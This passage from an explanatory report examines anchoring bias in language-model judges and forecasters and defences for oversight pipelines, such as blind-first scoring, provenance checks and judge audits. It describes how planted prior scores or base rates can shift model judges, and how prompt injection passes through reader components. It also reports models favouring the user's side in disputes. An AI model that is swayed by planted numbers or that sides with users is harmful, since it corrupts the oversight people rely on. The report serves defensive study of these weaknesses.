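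With the format, anchoring on random numbers fell in one model and rose in another. Qwen3-8B had almost copied the anchor, and its average anchoring index fell from 0.946 to 0.338. gpt-oss-120b had nearly ignored the anchor, and its index rose from 0.039 to 0.197. If the true answer is 600 and the anchors are 900 and 400, Qwen3-8B would answer about 880 and 409 without the format and 688 and 523 with it. gpt-oss-120b would answer about 610 and 591 without it and 650 and 554 with it. Jhang presents both changes as descriptive, not as confirmed effects.

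Five estimates in one reply are much weaker evidence than five independent opinions. The anchor is in the model's context when it generates all five, and each estimate after the first can also be influenced by the earlier ones. Averaging can cancel random differences between the estimates, but not an influence they share.

A smaller shift doesn't always mean better judgment either. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports how far models changed a probability after reading a sentence that should have raised or lowered it. Asking for five estimates reduced the average movement in the expected direction by 7.9 and 13.7 percentage points in two locally run models. Part of the reduction came from more answers moving the wrong way. The share that moved the right way did not fall, because some answers that had not moved before now moved correctly.

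Asking for several estimates can also make forecasts worse when the number shown to the model is true. In Jhang's test with base rates, the average error was 5.05 points for a direct answer, 7.75 for five unweighted estimates and 10.51 for five weighted ones. The extra error in the weighted version came from asking the model to produce weights, and using them to calculate the average made almost no difference.

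### Changing the model's activations

Developers with access to a model's internal values can try to weaken a bias by changing those values instead of the prompt. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind SynAnchors, did this with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B in *CogBias*. One group of biases they studied combines anchoring with neglect of base rates, the sunk-cost fallacy and a preference for the status quo. Prompts meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy on this group by 4.4%, although they worked well against a tendency to choose the first option in a list.

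Their method is called activation steering. The researchers gave the model pairs of prompts that were almost identical, except that one encouraged it to trust a mental shortcut and the other to question it. They subtracted the average activations for the second kind from those for the first, which gave a direction associated with trusting the shortcut. While the model answered new questions, they pushed its activations the opposite way:

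new activation = old activation − strength × direction

At the best settings, steering reduced the share of answers classed as biased by 27.9%, averaged over the two models, for the group of biases that includes anchoring. It also lowered average performance on 25 other benchmarks, by less than one percentage point for Llama and by 19 points for Qwen.

Random directions reduced bias almost as much as the calculated direction, which had an advantage of only 1.6%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing the model in general rather than removing a specific bias. The result for Qwen fits this explanation, because a model that performs much worse may also give fewer answers classed as biased. *CogBias* doesn't report a separate steering result for anchoring, so anchoring could have changed by more or less than the group average.

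### Averaging several judges

A panel of judges is a common remedy for unreliable scores, and it does reduce random error. But if every judge reads the same planted number, their scores may all shift in the same direction. Each judge's score then has three parts:

score = quality of the work + shared pull + the judge's own error

If the judges' own errors are independent, averaging *n* judges divides the typical size of those errors by the square root of *n*, but it doesn't reduce the pull toward the planted number that all the judges share.

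Suppose an answer deserves 4.2, the pass mark is 4.0 and each judge's own error has a standard deviation of 0.4. Without an anchor, one judge passes the answer about 69% of the time, and the average of eight judges passes it 92% of the time. Now suppose an old score lowers every judge's mark by 0.25, to an expected 3.95. One judge then passes the answer 45% of the time, and the panel passes it 36% of the time. The larger panel makes the wrong result more likely because averaging reduces the random error that sometimes lifts the score above the pass mark.

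The pull of 0.25 is realistic. Across the eight judges Kapetanovic and colleagues tested, the average shift was −0.247 and the median was −0.244, so taking a panel's middle score instead of its average wouldn't have helped much. The researchers did not test panels, so this is a calculation from the judges' separate results.

Choosing resistant judges could help more than adding judges. The three least affected, Gemma-2-9B and the two larger Llama models, had an average shift of only −0.035. But they might be worse at judging quality, and their resistance, measured on 20 texts, may not carry over to other work. For example, Llama-3.1-8B barely reacted to prior scores, but in the SynAnchors tests by Huang and colleagues, irrelevant numbers clearly affected its estimates on 29% of the questions that contained them.

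Averaging would cancel the pull if half the panel saw a number that was too high and the other half saw one that was too low by the same amount, but an attacker has no reason to arrange that.

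## Can checking where numbers come from protect an oversight pipeline?

Operators of model judges can often prevent anchoring on a number by keeping it out of the judge's prompt, since they decide what goes into each prompt. This is harder when the number is part of the submitted work or when the judge needs it. In those cases, the operator can still control when the judge sees the number and which part of the pipeline reads it, and can check whether it is genuine.

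### Leaving the number out

Kapetanovic and colleagues say the direct safeguard is to exclude irrelevant metadata where the workflow allows it. That metadata includes the attempt number and the revision notice, since the notice alone can lower a score. Staff can keep the old score in a database and compare it with the new one later.

Rachlinski and colleagues note that some jurisdictions apply the same idea to lawyers by banning them from naming figures, and they call such bans a promising strategy. US federal law, for example, forbids telling juries about damage caps in employment discrimination cases.

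Georgia tightened its rules on April 21, 2025, when the governor signed Senate Bill 68 (Alston & Bird, 2025). Miles Mediation's *Significant Changes Under Georgia’s New Tort Reform Legislation* quotes the central rule, which generally stops lawyers from mentioning a specific amount for noneconomic damages, such as pain and suffering, in front of the jury. The House version of the bill, the Georgia General Assembly's *SB 68*, let lawyers name a figure only after the evidence had closed, so jurors would hear all the evidence before they heard a number. The figure also needed a rational connection to the facts, and a lawyer who spoke twice could not change it in the second speech.

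Rachlinski and colleagues warn that bans may be too limited, because anchors can come from too many places to control. In their experiments, even the previous case affected the sentence given in the next. That effect is easier to prevent with model judges, because an operator can start a fresh call for each case that includes nothing from the last one.

The operator can't remove every number from the work being graded. A filter that deletes only phrases that look like marks, such as "4.8 out of 5", would miss "nearly full marks" and might delete a customer rating that a report needs to discuss.

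### Scoring first and revealing the number later

Sentencing guidelines are meant to make sentences consistent, but the recommended range can act as an anchor. Rachlinski and colleagues describe a remedy that they credit to Judge Mark Bennett. The judge studies the other relevant facts, settles on a tentative sentence, and only then reads the guidelines. The difference between the tentative and final sentences shows how far the guidelines moved the judge.

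Forensic scientists have a similar procedure called linear sequential unmasking. Fingerprint examiners, for example, analyse the mark from the crime scene before they see the suspect's print, so that the print doesn't lead them to look for matching features. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on this order partly because of the circular reasoning behind its mistaken identification of a man named Mayfield. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* adds that the procedure limits how much examiners may change their analysis after seeing the suspect's print, and that they should document any changes.

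One police force is considering going further by removing the similarity score its fingerprint software gives each possible match and shuffling the list of matches. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* warns that this score can bias the examiner, but says the force's idea needs more research.

A pipeline with a model judge could follow the same order:

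1. A fresh call scores the work from the rubric alone, and the pipeline stores the result.
2. A second call sees that score and the other numbers, and may propose a change if it can point to a reason in the work.
3. Ordinary code compares the two scores and sends any large change, or any change that crosses the pass mark, to a person.

The first call has to be actually blind, because asking a model to behave as if it were blind doesn't work well. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Some versions stated the person's race and gender, and a blind version stated neither. The table shows how far, on average, the log odds of a "yes" moved from the blind answer in either direction. A move of 1 multiplies or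 divides the odds by about 2.7.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender stated, no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Told not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Asked what it would have answered without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Shown a redacted copy after the full version | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The three instructions partly reduced the models' average bias for or against particular groups, and the redacted copy removed any detectable bias by race or gender. But both methods left individual answers further from the blind answers than they were with no instruction.

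A separate call worked much better. When the models received the answer of a fresh copy that had read only the redacted case, they mostly adopted it. This brought their answers closer to the blind ones than any other method did, and the answers showed no significant bias for or against any group.

The models were less reliable at arranging this themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy only 24% of the time, and about a third of its requests to the copy still contained gendered pronouns. If a prior score is always in the same field, ordinary code can remove it more reliably than a model can.

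A model that makes the final decision can also bring the bias back. In another experiment, models judged disputes between the user and someone else after seeing the verdict of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. This gap is a good reason to limit changes after the reveal instead of trusting the second score.

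These experiments tested race, gender and loyalty to the user, not numbers. But GPT-4.1 was also among the judges most affected by prior scores, so a similar approach seems worth testing on scores. The blind score may itself become an anchor in the second call, which would help the judge resist a planted number but could also make it too slow to accept a genuine correction.

### Separating the reader from the decider

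*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, by Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, reports experiments in which human judges also struggled to set aside information they weren't supposed to use, such as a demand disclosed during a settlement conference. Courts can avoid the problem by having one judge handle settlement talks or rule on which evidence to admit, and having a different judge or a jury decide the case without hearing what the first judge kept out.

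In a model pipeline, one component could read the untrusted text and fill in a fixed form, and a second could decide from the form alone. This makes prompt injection harder, because a well-designed form has no field that could carry a hidden command to the second component. A planted number is harder to stop. If the form has a field for a claimed success rate, a false rate passes through as ordinary data. If the form also asks for an overall rating, the planted number may already have influenced the rating the first component gives.

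Narrow questions leave less room for this. Instead of rating a summary of a drug trial, the reader could say whether it states the main result and quote the relevant sentence. Code can then check that the quotation appears in the text. If the author mentions that a tutor gave the work 4.8, the form has no field for that score. The reader's answers could still shift, just as false labels in the metadata changed some of GPT-4.1's compliance verdicts.

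A fixed formula, instead of a model, could turn the answers into a score, and a formula isn't subject to anchoring. Rachlinski and colleagues similarly think the only reliable solution for courts might be fairly tight sentencing guidelines and fixed schedules of damages, though they acknowledge that these would leave less room to treat each case individually. A grading formula has the same drawback, since it could give a low mark to an essay that is excellent in ways the checklist doesn't cover.

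### Checking figures against a protected record

A pipeline can verify many figures by comparing them with a source that the submitter can't edit.

| Figure | Independent check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prior score | Look it up in a log that only the pipeline can write to | The earlier judge was wrong or unusually lenient |
| Share of tests passed | Run the tests again | The tests cover too little |
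| Market price | Ask the exchange directly | A trader has temporarily moved the price |
| Base rate | Recalculate it from the original data | The data describe the wrong kind of case |

Code should compare the figures where possible, because a model judge would have to read the planted one to do so. If a figure fails the check, the pipeline should remove it rather than label it unverified. A label would leave the number in view and serve only as another warning, and warnings do not reliably work. Where only a model can assess a claim, a separate call should examine that claim alone. The models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment spotted an impossible statistic far more reliably when they assessed it in isolation.

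In the compliance experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1 lost 40 correct answers across the two groups of samples because of wrong labels in the metadata. In 17 of these cases the researchers had made up the label, so checking it against a protected log would have exposed it. In the other 23, the old classifier really had given the wrong label, so the label would have matched the log. A record check would therefore have prevented less than half of the harm, because it can show that an earlier judge gave a certain verdict but not that the verdict was right.

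This is a calculation from their results, not a test of the defence. Neither Kapetanovic and colleagues nor Jhang tested a provenance check against planted numbers, and Christian and Mazor tested blinding but not verification. The case for provenance checks is therefore mainly theoretical, and an attacker who knew about them might evade them.

### Tracking untrusted inputs

When a figure has no independent record to check it against, the pipeline can at least track provenance, meaning where each input came from and who could have altered it. This provenance has to stay attached to the information as it moves. If a model summarises an untrusted web page, the summary is untrusted too, and so is any score a judge gives after reading it. Security engineers call this taint tracking.

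The pipeline could then apply a rule that no untrusted number may decide an outcome on its own. Suppose a forecaster gives a 55% chance after reading a base rate on a web page, and the company will act on anything above 50%. The pipeline repeats the forecast without the page and gets 20%. Because the decision depends on that page, a person should check it before the company acts. The page may be accurate, so the change doesn't prove an attack.

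Removing inputs one at a time can miss a false figure that an attacker has put on two pages, because removing either page leaves the other and the forecast may hardly change. The pipeline would also have to test groups of pages, such as all those that share an owner or repeat the same figure. This takes more model calls, and an attacker can hide who owns a page.

In grading, the whole submission is untrusted, so an operator would learn very little from tagging its numbers as trusted or untrusted. A record of who benefits from a number, and whether they had any control over its source, would be more useful. A genuine mark from a lenient judge deserves less weight if the submission's author chose that judge.

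### Why a source label is not enough

Showing a judge the source of each number, so that it can decide how much to trust the number, can itself bias the judge. Germani and Spitale (2025) tested the effect of source labels on four models in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, which *Science Advances* later published under a slightly different title. The models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics, then rated their agreement with each statement ten times, once with no source and nine times with a different source named, often falsely.

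When the prompt named no source, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. When the prompt attributed the same statements to "a person from China", DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6.18% overall and by 24.43% on politics and international relations. On those topics, the fall was 14.22% for Grok 2 and 2.64% for o3-mini. Mistral's fall of 4.51% was not statistically significant.

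DeepSeek Reasoner gave 85% agreement to a statement in favour of recognising Taiwan as independent when the author was described as "a person", and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". The model's reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The argument was identical in both cases, so the author's nationality had no bearing on whether it was sound.

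An operator would struggle to correct for such effects because they vary with the topic. For example, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to Chinese people.

These labels described who wrote a statement, not how reliable a figure was. Jhang's comparison is closer to a planted number, and in it a "reliable source" label greatly increased the number's influence on two recent models. An attacker who can forge the label as well as the number may therefore gain more than from the number alone. If the judge needs labels, the pipeline should write them itself from its own records and keep them separate from any text a submitter could use to imitate them.

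The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary of the same study, suggests asking each question twice, with and without the source. Comparing the answers shows whether naming the source changed the result, but not which answer is better.

### What blinding costs

Hiding a number from a forecaster can do more harm than showing it a false one. In the earlier example of a company's risk of default, a planted base rate raised the forecast from about 8% to 50%. If the forecaster had no base rate and treated default and survival as equally likely, its forecast would be 90%, because the warning signal raises even odds to 9 to 1.

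That is an extreme case, since a capable model would probably know that most companies don't default in a given period, but it shows why blinding suits graders better than forecasters. Crowd prices are also useful to forecasters, so an operator would do better to fetch them directly from the market than to hide them.

Graders seem to lose little without scored examples, which helped GPT-5.4 only slightly in tests by Lail and Markham. Adding one sentence about what mattered most for each type of task, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7% with one score per answer, and from 81.5% to 83.6% with the average of eight scores. The sentence contained no score for a judge to anchor on, so it could replace a scored example at almost no extra cost.

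### Auditing a judge

An operator can measure a judge's susceptibility to anchoring by having it score the same works with no planted number, with a low one and with a high one, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Many of the works should be near the pass mark, where a small shift in score is most likely to change the result.

Suppose a judge's average score is 4.10 with no prior score, 3.85 with a prior score of 2.0 and 4.12 with a prior score of 4.8. The anchoring index is (4.12 − 3.85) / (4.8 − 2.0), or about 0.10, which looks harmless. But the index doesn't show that the low prior score lowered the average by 0.25 points, while the high one raised it by only 0.02. This judge is more vulnerable to someone sabotaging good work than to someone inflating weak work.

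The audit needs enough works to tell a real shift from chance. If each condition uses different works, the number needed is:

works per condition = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / shift)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it exists. To detect a shift of 0.1 when scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, the operator needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 / 0.1)², or about 190 works per condition.

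Scoring the same works in every condition takes fewer, because differences in quality between the works cancel out. What matters then is how much the shift varies from one work to another:

works = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the shifts / shift)²

If a work's scores in two conditions have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the shifts is about 0.22, and 39 works are enough for the audit. If the correlation is 0.5, the audit needs about 96 works.

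A standard deviation of 0.35 may be too low. In the results of Kapetanovic and colleagues, dividing each judge's average shift by its Cohen's d gives standard deviations from about 0.3 to 1.6. GPT-4.1's is about 0.61, which would raise the number of separate works needed per condition from 190 to about 580. A small pilot would give the operator a better estimate.

Having the judge score the same work repeatedly does not increase the number of works in the sample, as in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues. If the true shift varies between works with a standard deviation of 0.22, an audit of 20 works has a standard error of at least 0.05, however many times the judge scores each work. Such an audit could reliably detect a shift of about 0.14, but not 0.1.

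If the audit finds a shift, the operator can add a fourth condition that replaces the prior score with an irrelevant number, such as a file reference, to check whether the extra metadata alone explains the shift.

An audit that tests only one low and one high number may miss the version an attacker would choose. The operator can try many values and wordings on one set of works, but the most damaging version will look more harmful than it is, because it was selected partly by luck. Testing that version again on new works gives a fairer estimate.
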